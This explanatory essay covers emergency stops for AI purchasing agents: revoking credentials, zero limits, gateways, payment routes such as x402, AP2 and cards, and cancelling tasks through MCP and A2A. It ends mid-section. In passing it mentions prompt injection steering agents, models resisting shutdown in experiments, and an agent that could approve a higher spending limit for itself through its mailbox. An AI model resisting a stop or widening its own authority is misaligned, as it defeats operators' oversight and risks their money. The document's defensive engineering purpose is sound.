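# Emergency stops for autonomous AI agents, and telling counterparties that an agent has stopped

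## What has to stop when an AI agent is stopped

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending a payment or placing an order, without a person approving each step. The person or organisation that runs the agent is its operator. A counterparty is anyone outside the operator's control who deals with the agent, such as a merchant, a supplier or another firm's agent. Agents have begun to spend money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes payment cards that financial technology firms are building for agents, with authority that ranges from a single transaction to a recurring budget.

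An emergency stop, or kill switch, is any control meant to halt an agent's actions quickly. An operator may want one because the agent is ordering the wrong goods, because an attacker has steered it with instructions hidden in a web page, or because a bill looks odd and nobody yet knows why. The security company CrowdStrike has a new product called AI Kill Switch, and Microsoft and Cisco are building their own safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

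An AI agent that spends money has several parts, often on machines that belong to different firms, and stopping one part can leave the others running.

### The parts of an agent

The model only produces text. To buy a box of printer paper, it writes a request in an agreed format to run a payment tool with certain values, and another program has to carry out the request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness. In Joshi's description, the harness calls the model, reads the reply, runs any tools the reply names, returns the results to the model, and repeats until the work is done. Joshi treats the model as untrusted, so a permission layer in the harness determines whether each request goes ahead.

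The program that executes the model's output is conventional software, so conventional measures halt it, whatever text the model produces. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that when models resist shutdown in experiments, the resistance has no effect until a program executes it.

Around the program sit the other parts:

- **Tools** are the functions the program can run, such as a web search, an e-mail account or a checkout.
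- **Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the program use those accounts. An agent that pays a vendor twice does so with a real employee or system login, PYMNTS points out, so the second payment can look as legitimate to the vendor as the first.
- **The payment source** is a card, bank account or wallet, usually with a limit. The limit is a crude stand-in for permission. An agent can stay within it and still exceed its purchasing authority, as PYMNTS notes, for instance by buying headphones on a card that the company meant for office supplies.
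- **Sub-agents** are further agents that the first one starts in order to hand off part of the work. They may run inside the same program, or elsewhere with credentials of their own.

Some agents also carry a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay, within what limits and until when. Google announced one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the credential provider (the firm that supplies the card or wallet details), the merchant's payment processor and any card network involved. A user who will be absent when the agent buys first approves an "open" mandate, which contains only constraints, such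 as a list of merchants or a budget. The user approves it on a screen that no language model controls, and it is signed either with the user's own credential or by the company that provides the agent. Later the agent uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for one purchase and presents both mandates together. The recipients check the signatures and constraints with deterministic code and return signed receipts. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and its sample open mandates last an hour.

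### Four places to stop it

The operator stops the **running process** by killing the program or ordering it to stop. Joshi argues that a well-built program then starts no tools and sends no new requests to the model. But the credentials remain valid, sub-agents on other machines keep running, and a tool that was already running may continue too. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in his own program three times. Each time, the program immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but the command ran to the end.

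Stopping an agent includes revoking its credentials, which means withdrawing them before they expire. The program keeps running and may keep sending requests, but any service that checks the credentials will reject them. Revocation doesn't stop work that a service has already accepted, or disable a second credential that the operator forgot or never knew about. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that a queued job can still act after the process has been killed and the first token revoked.

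**The budget.** The operator sets the spending limit to zero. New payments fail, and everything that costs nothing at the time continues: the agent can still send e-mails, agree to delivery dates, or order on account and leave the invoice for later. Nor does a lower limit recall money that the agent has already committed. Under AP2's budget rule, the checker adds the requested amount to the total already spent under the mandate and accepts the payment if the sum stays within the ceiling. That test runs once, at approval. (A cap on what the model costs to run is a separate control. Joshi describes caps of this type as halting a run "at or just after" the limit, since checks made only after the model's reply can overshoot while tools are running.)

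A **gateway** is a checkpoint outside the agent that admits or refuses each tool call or payment. Closing it blocks every new action but leaves the program running, which is useful if someone wants to ask the program what it was doing. Khan (2026) built a gateway of this kind in *Stop Means Stop* and found that it added about one millisecond to each write, so delay is a weak argument against having one. Khan's guarantee holds only if every path to an outside effect runs through the gateway, and a tool that opens its own connection bypasses it. Closing the gateway also doesn't stop actions it has already admitted.

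Perez gives a longer list of six sites where an agent can be halted, including the model provider's servers, the processors they run on and the electricity supply. A firm that runs a purchasing agent on a rented model seldom controls any of those. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs of what the agent did, and halting the agent at any of the six sites does not recall a message already sent or cancel an order already placed.

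### Commit points and in-flight actions

Whether a stop can still prevent an action depends on how far the action has got. The commit point is the moment after which the party that started an action can no longer withdraw it. Khan's two examples are handing an e-mail over for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment. Drafting the e-mail and submitting a payment request to a gateway that has not yet approved or declined it both come before the commit point. An in-flight action is one that began before the stop and has not yet reached its commit point.

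It is hard to tell when a payment can no longer be recalled, because it passes through several stages that a layperson would call "paying". With a card, the agent signs, the card issuer approves, the merchant captures (asks to collect the money), and the funds settle between banks, often a day or more later. On Khan's definition, the commit point is the capture, so a payment can be past recall before the money moves.

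### A purchasing agent stopped at 14:00

The rest of the argument is easier to follow with one case in view. A company runs a purchasing agent with a budget of $5,000 a day, and at 14:00 the operator stops it. At that moment:

- (a) the agent is considering a $400 order and has sent nothing;
- (b) it has signed a $900 payment that has not settled;
- (c) it has paid $1,200 for goods that the seller has not yet shipped;
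- (d) a sub-agent with its own credential is working on a $300 task;
- (e) a supplier is holding stock for the agent until 17:00 and knows nothing of the stop.

If there were no other purchases that day, the agent has used $2,100 of its budget and could spend $2,900 more before midnight. Preventing it from spending that $2,900 is the easy part. The table shows the five items for each of the four places to stop.

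| | Kill the process | Revoke the agent's credential | Set its budget to zero | Close the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) $400 order | Ends | Agent cannot pay | Agent cannot pay, but could order on account | Ends |
| (b) $900 signed payment | Goes on if the signature has left the program | Goes on unless a later check looks up the credential | Goes on if the budget check came earlier | Goes on if the gateway has admitted it |
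| (c) $1,200 paid | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| (d) $300 sub-agent task | Goes on if the sub-agent runs elsewhere | Goes on under its own credential | Cannot pay if it shares the budget | Ends if its calls use the same gateway |
| (e) Stock on hold | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

All four methods deal reasonably well with the $400 order, which is what most people picture when they think of a kill switch. The $900 payment is harder because it is in flight until the merchant captures it and committed after that, and an operator looking at a dashboard at 14:00 may be unable to tell whether the capture has happened. Whether the sub-agent stops depends on how somebody set up its credential and budget weeks earlier. AP2 has no standard way to handle this, since its current version leaves passing mandates between shopping agents out of scope.

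No stop cancels the $1,200 purchase or releases the stock on hold, and a stop can make both situations worse. The seller of the $1,200 goods may write to ask whether a substitute colour will do, and get no reply. The supplier may turn away another buyer at 15:00 to keep the stock for a customer that is no longer there. If the program kept its note of the hold only in memory, killing the process also erases the operator's own record that the supplier is waiting.

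### Why one button is not enough

Perez, a law professor, compares AI agents with older machines and distinguishes four kinds of stop. An escalator has a red button that anyone may press, because the danger is visible and halting is generally safe. A process plant has no such button. Its heat and pressure are kept under control while it runs, so an abrupt halt can cause the release that operators want to prevent, and trained staff must shut it down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train endangers the next. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the rear guard of a stalled train to go at least three-quarters of a mile back up the line and place small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. The fourth kind is stopping a distributed agent, which runs across models, tools and services belonging to different parties. No single party can stop all of it, and the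 system itself may work around the attempt.

Stopping the agent at 14:00 calls for several of these approaches at once. The $400 order is like the escalator, since stopping it abruptly does little harm. The $900 payment and the $1,200 purchase are more like the plant, since someone has to finish or unwind them in a sensible order. The supplier, like the following train, needs to be told about the stop.

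Two disputes follow, the first over how to halt the agent. Some favour a hard stop, which cuts off its money and credentials at once and leaves people to sort out any unfinished work. Others favour a graceful pause, in which the agent takes no new work, finishes or unwinds what it has begun, and saves its state so it can resume. A third group would give the agent only short-lived authority, a lease that expires unless someone renews it. The second dispute is over whether and how the operator should tell the supplier, and everyone in the supplier's position, that the agent is offline, or let them find out when a transaction fails.

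## The case for cutting off money and credentials at once

An operator who uses an emergency stop often does not know what has gone wrong. The agent may have misread its instructions, or an attacker may be steering it, and finding out which can take hours. A hard stop works the same way in both cases, because a card issuer, wallet provider or identity service refuses the agent's requests whatever text the model produces.

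An orderly pause depends more on the agent, which has to report what it has begun and then undo it even though it is under suspicion. AP2 assumes that prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model reads, cannot be reliably prevented, so it treats every language model in a transaction as a potential attacker. On that assumption, it makes little sense to rely on the suspect agent for the clean-up.

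A hard stop is also easy to test. The operator applies it to an agent with a small balance, attempts a payment and checks that the provider refuses it. A pause has to be tested in every state the agent might be in, such as a half-filled basket or a refund in progress, and each new tool adds more states.

While a faulty agent runs, the loss grows until someone understands the fault, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. A complete hard stop limits further loss to what the agent has already signed and what others already have permission to draw. If left running, the purchasing agent from the previous section could spend another $2,900 before midnight and $5,000 every day after that. Stopping it at 14:00 leaves one signed payment of $900, to a known payee.

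### The record from automated trading

The older evidence comes from stock trading, where programs have long sent orders without a person approving each one. On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its order-routing software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, staff had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. While handling 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the system ran.

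Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and its staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made the problem worse because the old function began running on those too. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. Supporters of hard stops can fairly conclude that a firm should stop trading before diagnosing the fault, and that its limits should be able to block orders. If the losses built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have held them to about $51 million.

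The European Union requires this kind of control from firms that trade by algorithm. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, they must be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues they connect to. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order.

The European duty goes further than a zero limit because it covers orders the firm has already sent. The firm can cancel those orders because an exchange generally lets the sender withdraw an order until someone trades against it, but completed trades stand. When Knight's system stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of stock in 80 companies and was short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. A payment system may not give the payer a comparable right, so evidence from trading does not automatically apply to purchasing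 agents.

### What a zero limit does on each payment route

A program checks each payment against the spending limit at one point during processing. Lowering the limit affects only payments that haven't yet been checked, so its effect depends on when each payment route runs the check.

#### A signing service

Fireblocks provides a signing service for agents that pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The agent never holds the private key that controls the money. It sends each payment request to Fireblocks, which checks it against the company's rules before signing. These rules can include a cap per payment, a cap per hour or day, and a list of permitted recipients. The spending limits are not in the agent's own code, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer it runs on. Once the operator lowers the caps, Fireblocks rejects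 the next request that exceeds them.

Fireblocks recommends that companies require two approvers for any change to the rules, so that nobody can quietly widen an agent's authority. A company that follows this advice also needs two people to narrow that authority, which is a drawback in an emergency. Revoking the agent's own login to the service may be quicker, and Fireblocks lets a company do that for one agent without affecting the rest.

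Cutting off an agent's money and credentials does not recall a payment that Fireblocks has already signed. These payments use x402, a Coinbase protocol in which a website answers a request with a price and the agent replies with a signed payment authorisation. Another party, the facilitator, then submits the authorisation to the blockchain on the merchant's behalf, by which time the operator no longer controls it.

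The most common form of x402 payment uses Ethereum's *ERC-3009* standard. The payer signs six values: the sender, the recipient, the amount, a start time, an end time and a random number that identifies the payment. The token contract, a program on the blockchain that keeps the balances, moves the money only if the signature is valid, the current time falls between the two limits and nobody has used the number before. A signed payment therefore expires at its end time without anyone having to act.

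The payer can end it sooner by signing a cancellation for the same number. The standard makes cancellation optional, so a token may not support it. Cancelling also requires the payer's key and a record of the number, so an operator who has already destroyed the key, or who kept no log of what the agent signed, cannot cancel.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested cancellation on a local copy of the deployed code for USDC, Circle's dollar stablecoin. In the test, 300 randomly generated payments were cancelled, and every later attempt to collect them failed. But a cancellation works only if the blockchain processes it before the payment, and whoever holds the signature can submit the payment at any moment. The holder cannot divert the money, because the signature fixes the recipient and the amount. In a sample of 26,653 USDC payments settled between May and November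 2026 on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, 98.7% took a form that any holder of the signature could have submitted.

This matters little for most x402 payments. The median payment in the sample had 296 seconds left before expiry when it settled, which fits a common default of five minutes, and the median amount was about half a cent. But 0.6% of payments had more than 30 days left. An operator who wants a hard stop to work quickly should set short expiry times well before any emergency.

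#### AP2's budget

An AP2 budget has no dial that the operator can turn to zero. The ceiling is part of the signed mandate, so altering it breaks the signature, and signing a second mandate with a lower ceiling leaves the first in force. Suppose the purchasing agent's budget takes this form. The $400 order would raise the running total from $2,100 to $2,500, well under the $5,000 ceiling, and the checker would approve it after 14:00 just as it would have before. (The total never resets, so a daily budget also needs a new mandate each day.)

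Version 0.2 of AP2 defines no step for withdrawing a mandate before it expires, and it makes the expiry field optional. AP2's designers advise agent providers to offer a way to manage active mandates, but that puts the control in software the operator may no longer trust.

The operator has to stop the payment somewhere else. The agent needs its own key to close a mandate for each purchase, so taking away that key prevents new purchases. The credential provider can also refuse to issue the payment token that the merchant needs. If it has already issued the token, the payment can complete unless the provider, the card network or the merchant's processor invalidates it. AP2 allows them to do this to prevent double spending, but does not require it. Nobody has much practical experience with this. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment of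 AP2 to examine and had to build their own.

#### A virtual card

The issuer of a virtual card checks the spending limit when a merchant asks it to approve a purchase. Approval places a hold on the money until the merchant collects it, a step called capture, which often happens when the goods ship. If the operator sets the limit to zero between approval and capture, the issuer declines new purchases, but the merchant can still collect the held money. Normally only the merchant can withdraw an approval, by sending a reversal. Otherwise, the hold commonly lasts from several days to a month, depending on the card network and the type of merchant.

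Freezing the card generally has the same gap, since a freeze also works by declining new approvals. Some merchants may also capture more than the original hold, as restaurants do with tips. After capture, the operator can seek a refund or dispute the charge, but neither is quick. Of the routes described here, a card can leave a signed payment open the longest in ordinary use.

#### A stablecoin wallet with limits

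Circle also offers wallets for agents. Under Circle's *Custom policies*, the operator sets caps per transaction, day, week and month, and Circle rejects any transfer request that exceeds one. The caps apply only to requests that go through Circle. If the wallet has granted another address an allowance, a standing permission to draw tokens, that address can keep drawing without passing Circle's checks. In all 300 trials in tests by You and colleagues, a holder of an unlimited allowance could still take money 30 days after the purchase mandate expired.

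An x402 payment that the agent has already signed can also survive. Alexandra's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC (2026)* advises operators to treat such a payment as live until the facilitator reports a final result. Operators have more recourse with a transfer that the wallet has submitted but the blockchain has not yet confirmed, because Circle's *Command reference* includes a command for cancelling pending transactions.

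### Zero limits, frozen accounts, revoked keys and empty wallets

People use these terms loosely, and in an emergency an operator may think one measure has had the effect of another. The measures differ most in what happens to a payment the agent has already signed.

| | What changes | Signed stablecoin payment | Approved card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero limit | The provider refuses new payments | Can settle until it expires | Merchant can capture |
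| Frozen account | The provider blocks the account | Fails if the token contract enforces the freeze; can settle if the wallet provider only stops signing | Merchant can usually capture |
| Revoked key or login | The agent cannot sign or request new payments | Can settle until it expires | Merchant can capture |
| Emptied wallet | No money remains to move | Fails while the wallet is empty | Issuer usually pays the merchant and the operator owes the issuer |

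Emptying the wallet seems the most thorough option for stablecoins, because it blocks every signed payment at once and the operator doesn't need a list of them. But the operator's own transfer has to reach the blockchain before those payments do. The block may also be temporary. In ERC-3009's sample code, a transfer that fails for lack of funds does not use up the payment's identifying number, so the same signature works again if money arrives before it expires. Fireblocks recommends keeping balances small and refilling them on a schedule. If the operator empties the wallet but leaves that schedule running, the next refill may pay for the purchase they meant to block.

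### Settings that reopen spending

Setting a spending limit to zero may not reliably stop payments. Ripple's *Policy best practices*, written for users of its digital-asset wallets, warns against zero or negative limits because they "block all transactions or behave unpredictably". An operator who plans to stop an agent this way should test beforehand that a zero limit blocks every transaction. Ripple also gives a rule for a particular recipient precedence over a general rule, so a company could cut its general limit to almost nothing while a much larger limit for a trusted supplier still applied.

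If all the rules are deleted, Ripple's wallet refuses any transaction in an asset that has no policy, while Circle's applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month.

That default causes trouble when an operator tries to tighten a limit on a Circle wallet. Alexandra warns against running "limit reset" during an incident, because it restores the default and so reopens spending, and recommends tightening the live limit instead. But according to Circle's documentation, the operator has to reset the old limit before setting a stricter one, because "limit set" only creates a new rule and fails if a rule of that type already exists in the same scope.

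Resetting the rules changes the spending limit to $100 a month, which is a drastic cut for a wallet limited to $5,000 a day but lets an agent with a $20 monthly cap spend up to five times as much until the new rule takes effect. Resetting the rules for one blockchain also removes any lists of permitted and blocked recipients there. Circle requires a separate e-mailed code to confirm each command, so the gap between the reset and the new rule lasts at least as long as it takes someone to find the second code.

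If the existing limit is global, an operator can avoid the reset by leaving that limit alone and adding a very low one on each blockchain the agent uses. Circle enforces the stricter limit when both apply. Circle sends the confirmation codes to the email address used for the agent's session, so it is also worth checking who can read that mailbox. An agent with access could approve a higher limit for itself.

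### Cutting off credentials

An agent with a spending limit of zero can still send messages and place orders on account, so supporters of a hard stop want its credentials revoked as well. With credentials, too, blocking new permissions is easier than revoking those already granted.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes a kill switch for AI agents with three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens, which are temporary passes the agent shows to a service in place of a password. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but the ones it holds stay valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them. If the agent obtained a one-hour token at 13:50 and the administrator completes the three steps at 14:00 without revoking it, the agent still has access until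 14:50.

Administrators have to trigger Okta's switch manually, although Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Those who want a fast response have to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps. Separately, some services may not honour a revoked token.

Logging out can be even weaker. Circle's logout command deletes the credential files from the computer it runs on but does not revoke the session with Circle. A session lasts seven days, according to Alexandra, so the operator has to log out on every machine that ran the software. The operator also has to block the agent from the mailbox it could use to log back in. If someone has imported the wallet's private key into local software, Circle's spending policies do not cover payments made with that software.

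Coinbase offers a different arrangement. The wallet's owner records on the blockchain that a named spender may draw a certain amount within a certain period. Revoking that permission is also a blockchain operation. Alexandra advises waiting until the permission shows as revoked before relying on the revocation.

The order of the steps matters. Alexandra recommends tightening the limit first, while a person still has a working session, then ending the session and replacing the credentials. The ERC-3009 rules suggest also cancelling any signed payments before replacing the credentials, while someone still holds the key.

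### How much to stop at once

A hard stop need not shut down everything a company runs. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells an Agent Kill Switch with four scopes. An operator can stop:

- a single request, if one call went wrong;
- a session, if one conversation has gone astray;
- an agent instance, if the fault runs through its behaviour;
- a whole tenant, meaning everything in one customer's account.

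The third option is probably right for the purchasing agent at 14:00, since nobody yet knows whether the trouble is confined to one order. Stopping the tenant would also halt agents that are working properly. But a narrow stop might miss the fault, so an operator who is unsure has reason to start wide and narrow the stop later.

MuleSoft enforces the stop at its model proxies, the gateways between agents and language models. The company says every proxy blocks a stopped agent's traffic at once, and neighbouring agents reject its requests too. The agent can then no longer use a model to make new decisions. The stop would not recall a payment request already on its way to a bank or wallet provider, so the spending limit still matters.

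A single Restore command returns the agent to its state before the stop. MuleSoft argues that this makes it rational to stop an agent on suspicion alone, because a false alarm causes only seconds of downtime. That argument is good for an agent that was only reading and writing text, but weaker for one that was buying things, because Restore cannot bring back an offer that a seller withdrew in the meantime. MuleSoft publishes no measurements with these claims. Its advice to rehearse a stop and a restore on a non-production agent is sensible for any product of this kind.

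### The $400 order and the $900 payment

A hard stop can block the $400 order, which the agent has not yet sent. Fireblocks refuses to sign, the card issuer declines, or Circle rejects the transfer. Even Circle's default limit would block the order, though the agent could still make four payments of $25. Under AP2, the operator has to withhold the agent's key or ask the credential provider to refuse, because the budget check would let the order through. Revoking the agent's supplier login prevents it from ordering on account.

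Suppose the agent signed the $900 payment through x402 at 13:58, with the usual five-minute window. The operator has until 14:03 to record a cancellation on the blockchain or empty the wallet, and the facilitator can settle the payment at any time before then. If neither has acted by 14:03, the payment lapses. If it is a card payment instead, the merchant may be able to capture the $900 next week, even if the card's limit stays at zero.

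In both cases it is prudent to count the $900 as spent until there is proof that the payment failed. Fireblocks recommends comparing the facilitator's records with the transfers on the blockchain, which would show whether this payment went through. The operator may not want to block it. Cancelling is urgent if an attacker chose the payee, but cancelling payment for an ordinary delivery leaves the operator owing a supplier who did nothing wrong, and a zero limit does not distinguish between the two payments.

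### The objection about half-finished work

The main objection to a hard stop is that it can interrupt work that is safe only once it is complete. If an agent stops after paying for a non-refundable flight but before booking the hotel, its user is worse off than if it had stopped before paying for the flight or after booking the hotel.

Fixing what the agent did may also require the powers that the stop removed. Returning goods can mean paying for postage, which a spending limit of zero blocks. Cancelling a booking can require the login that the operator has just revoked. Knight's losses came from positions it still held after the orders ended, and somebody had to trade again to close them.

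Supporters answer that people can finish the agent's work with their own cards and logins, and that a known list of unfinished tasks is better than an agent still spending for unknown reasons. This argument is persuasive when an attacker is in control or money is leaving quickly, but it depends on the list surviving the stop. It is least persuasive when the alarm turns out to be false. An operator can restore the spending limit, but by then a hotel may have given the room the agent was booking to someone else.

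## The case for an orderly pause

Stopping an agent can do more harm than letting it run for another ten minutes. For example, an agent stopped partway through booking a trip can leave the traveller with a flight and no hotel. Supporters of an orderly pause would have the operator block new work immediately, then bring each unfinished task to a deliberately chosen end.

Some systems are safe only while part of them keeps running. Perez recounts how, in July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the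 town, and 47 people died. A purchasing agent can hardly do harm on that scale, but its parts can depend on each other in the same way, since the login an operator wants to revoke may be the only means of cancelling an order.

### Stop categories in machines and process plants

Machine designers settled a version of this question long ago. IEC 60204-1, the international safety standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

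- Category 0 removes power immediately, and the machine comes to rest by itself.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Category 1 exists for machines like a heavy grinding wheel, which may spin for minutes after the power is cut. Its motor can brake it much faster if it still has current. Escalators can also have two kinds of stop. Perez describes a "glide stop" on the Washington Metro, meant for non-emergencies, that brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. The emergency button acts at once and can injure riders.

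For an agent, power corresponds to money and credentials. A hard stop is category 0, a pause that finishes outstanding work and then revokes the credentials is category 1, and a pause that leaves the agent idle with its credentials intact is category 2. The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the designer chooses between them in advance by assessing the machine's risks. This restriction supports a pause that ends with the credentials revoked and counts against one that leaves them intact, since an idle agent with a budget could start spending again as soon as a bug or an attacker reactivated it.

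The order of the steps also matters in a refinery or chemical plant. Engineers fit a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, logic and valves and is normally separate from the controls that run the plant. When a reading such as pressure crosses a threshold, this system brings the plant to a safe state that the engineers defined beforehand. These systems are commonly designed to do the same when power or a signal is lost.

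US workplace law allows for an orderly shutdown even when a court closes an operation because of imminent danger. Perez notes that the court's order cannot shut out the people needed to halt the operation "in a safe and orderly manner". An operator who revokes all of an agent's logins at once shuts those people out, unless they have their own logins.

### What "a safe state" means for an agent

The European Union's AI Act uses the engineers' phrase. Article 14 requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". (An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so for its operator the phrase is a model to follow and not a legal duty.)

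The Act doesn't define a safe state. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that defines one or sets the order of steps for a stop. China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots come a little closer than the rest, since they require a provider to keep the relevant records when it stops a service because of a major security threat. Perez also discusses California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

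The gap in the legislation is understandable because a safe state is harder to define for an agent than for a press or a reactor. Engineers can define the safe state of a press or a reactor by physical readings, such as no movement and a pressure below some value. An agent's state includes promises to other people, recorded on machines that the operator can't inspect. Killing the purchasing agent's process and setting its budget to zero stops it from spending more of the company's money, but the supplier holding stock until 17:00 is still exposed. The firm that builds the stop button can't know which orders a customer's agent will have outstanding when somebody presses it. Perez adds that the result depends on which part of the system the operator halted and what survived each step.

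So the operator has to write the definition. For the purchasing agent, it might require that no new payment can leave and that a list kept outside the agent shows every order, hold and payment begun before the stop. Each item on the list would have a deadline and a named person with the logins needed to act.

### The steps of a pause

Getting to that state takes six steps:

1. Refuse new work. The gateway rejects new purchases, new promises and new sub-agents. This comes first because otherwise the list in the next step keeps growing.
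2. List the in-flight actions, along with completed ones that still need attention, such as the $1,200 order.
3. Finish, cancel or compensate each item. To compensate is to take a further action that makes up for one that nobody can simply reverse, such as sending goods back for a refund.
4. Save the state, including reference numbers and whatever the agent was about to do, so that it doesn't buy the same thing twice after a restart.
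5. Report what finished, what the pause undid and what remains open.
6. Wait for permission to resume, which has to come from outside the agent.

Compiling the list is the hard part. Tian Pan, a software engineer, recommends writing every tool call to a durable table before the program issues it. Each row holds the intended action, the request and its reference number, the reply, the final status and the status of any compensating action. The model's own account is a poor substitute because it disappears if the program crashes, and because a model may count any well-formed reply as a success even when the outside service did something slightly different.

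Pan argues that whoever connects a tool to the agent should write its compensating action at the same time, because a model with fifty tools has no general way to determine how to undo each of them. Compensations can also fail, for example when a refund request times out or the seller refuses it. The program running the pause then has to retry from the point of failure and, if the retries keep failing, hand the item to a person. Pan offers engineering advice without measurements, but the approach is an old one that database engineers call a saga, meaning a series of steps with a compensation for each.

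Pan also says that the person who connects a tool should record whether its effects are reversible, open to compensation or irreversible. That record helps an operator choose how to stop each action.

| Type of action | Example | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hold on stock | Either | Releasing the hold later costs little, if somebody still has a login |
| Refundable | Paid goods that have not shipped | Pause | The refund needs a working login and may cost more later |
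| Irreversible, before the commit point | A non-refundable ticket in the basket | Hard stop | Nothing can repair the purchase afterwards |
| Irreversible, after the commit point | The ticket bought, the hotel not yet booked | Pause | Somebody can still decide whether to finish the trip |

An action can move from one row to another while people are dealing with it. Many sellers will cancel an order free of charge until they dispatch it, then accept a return at the buyer's expense for some weeks, and after that accept nothing. A list of in-flight actions is therefore of limited use without times.

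For irreversible actions, Pan suggests splitting each tool call into two steps. The tool first prepares the action, then checks that the agent still has permission before committing it. When the operator pauses the agent, prepared actions lapse. This works only if a tool has a gap between preparing and committing, and many outside services don't have one. A card payment has a gap between approval and capture, but the merchant controls capture.

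### Cancelling work on somebody else's system

The work an operator wants to cancel is often running on another firm's software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly at a different company. In both, a cancellation is a request that the other side tries to honour.

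Each protocol calls a piece of work a task and gives it a state that the requester can look up. The MCP states below are from the Tasks extension in the protocol's July 2026 release (Daniel Vaughan, 2026). The A2A states are from version 1.0, which was frozen in March 2026 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

| | MCP Tasks | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Working | Submitted, working |
| Waiting for the other party | Input required | Input required, authentication required |
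| Ended | Completed, failed, cancelled | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected |
| Placeholder | None | Unspecified |

Neither protocol has a state for "paused". The closest is waiting for input, and the party doing the work puts a task into that state. Cancelling is not a substitute, because A2A accepts no further messages on a cancelled task and resuming the work means starting a new one.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification requires a server that receives a cancellation only to acknowledge it. The acknowledgement is empty, so it doesn't show what the server has already done. The task may stay in the working state, and may end as completed if the work finished first. "Completed" also covers tool calls that returned an error, so somebody has to read the result.

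MCP also lets the program that requested a cancellation delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the request. This is convenient in ordinary use, but a program running a pause should keep those records, because nobody can check how the task ended without its reference number.

A2A likewise guarantees only an attempt to cancel a task. The reply contains the task's updated state, or an error if the task had already ended. A2A also has a command that lists tasks and can filter them by state, which helps in listing in-flight actions. The command returns only the tasks that the caller's credentials allow it to see, so an operator who revokes those credentials first may lose access to the list and the ability to cancel the tasks on it.

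The designers could hardly have promised more, because the other system may have passed the commit point by the time a cancellation arrives, and no message can change that. Suppose the purchasing agent and the sub-agent it gave the $300 task communicate through A2A. At 14:01 the operator's software asks for a cancellation, and the reply shows the task still working. At 14:03 the state changes to completed, because the sub-agent had already placed its order. Software that stopped checking at 14:01 would leave a $300 purchase off the list.

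### Stopping new spending while honouring old commitments

In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, but aircraft already in the air could complete their "soonest planned landing", as Perez notes. A graduated stop similarly cuts an agent's limit on new spending to zero at once, while letting payments on existing commitments continue under tighter control.

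At 14:00, the operator takes away the purchasing agent's power to sign payments and place orders. A separate controller, which may be a simple program or a person, receives a narrower permission. Suppose the $900 payment lapses at 14:03 without settling, and the company still owes the money for an ordinary delivery. The controller may pay that payee up to $900, once, after confirming that the first attempt failed. Wallet providers such as Fireblocks already offer spending caps and lists of permitted recipients, which can implement most of these limits. The controller can spend at most $900, compared with the $2,900 that the agent could have spent before midnight.

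The controller shouldn't honour every commitment automatically, since an attacker may have chosen the payee. A sensible rule is to pay only what a person has checked, and to examine most closely the commitments the agent made after the first sign of trouble.

The graduated design combines a hard stop for the agent with a pause for the business it was doing. It also greatly reduces the losses from a slow clean-up. At Knight Capital's rate of loss, a ten-minute wind-down with the faulty program still trading would have cost about $100 million, and no half-finished order could have justified that. Once new spending is blocked, delay matters mainly for the items on the list that have deadlines.

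### The $1,200 order under each kind of stop

The $1,200 purchase is a fair test because the agent has paid and the seller has not shipped. Suppose the seller cancels unshipped orders for free, plans to ship this one at 16:00, and keeps 15% of the price of returned goods.

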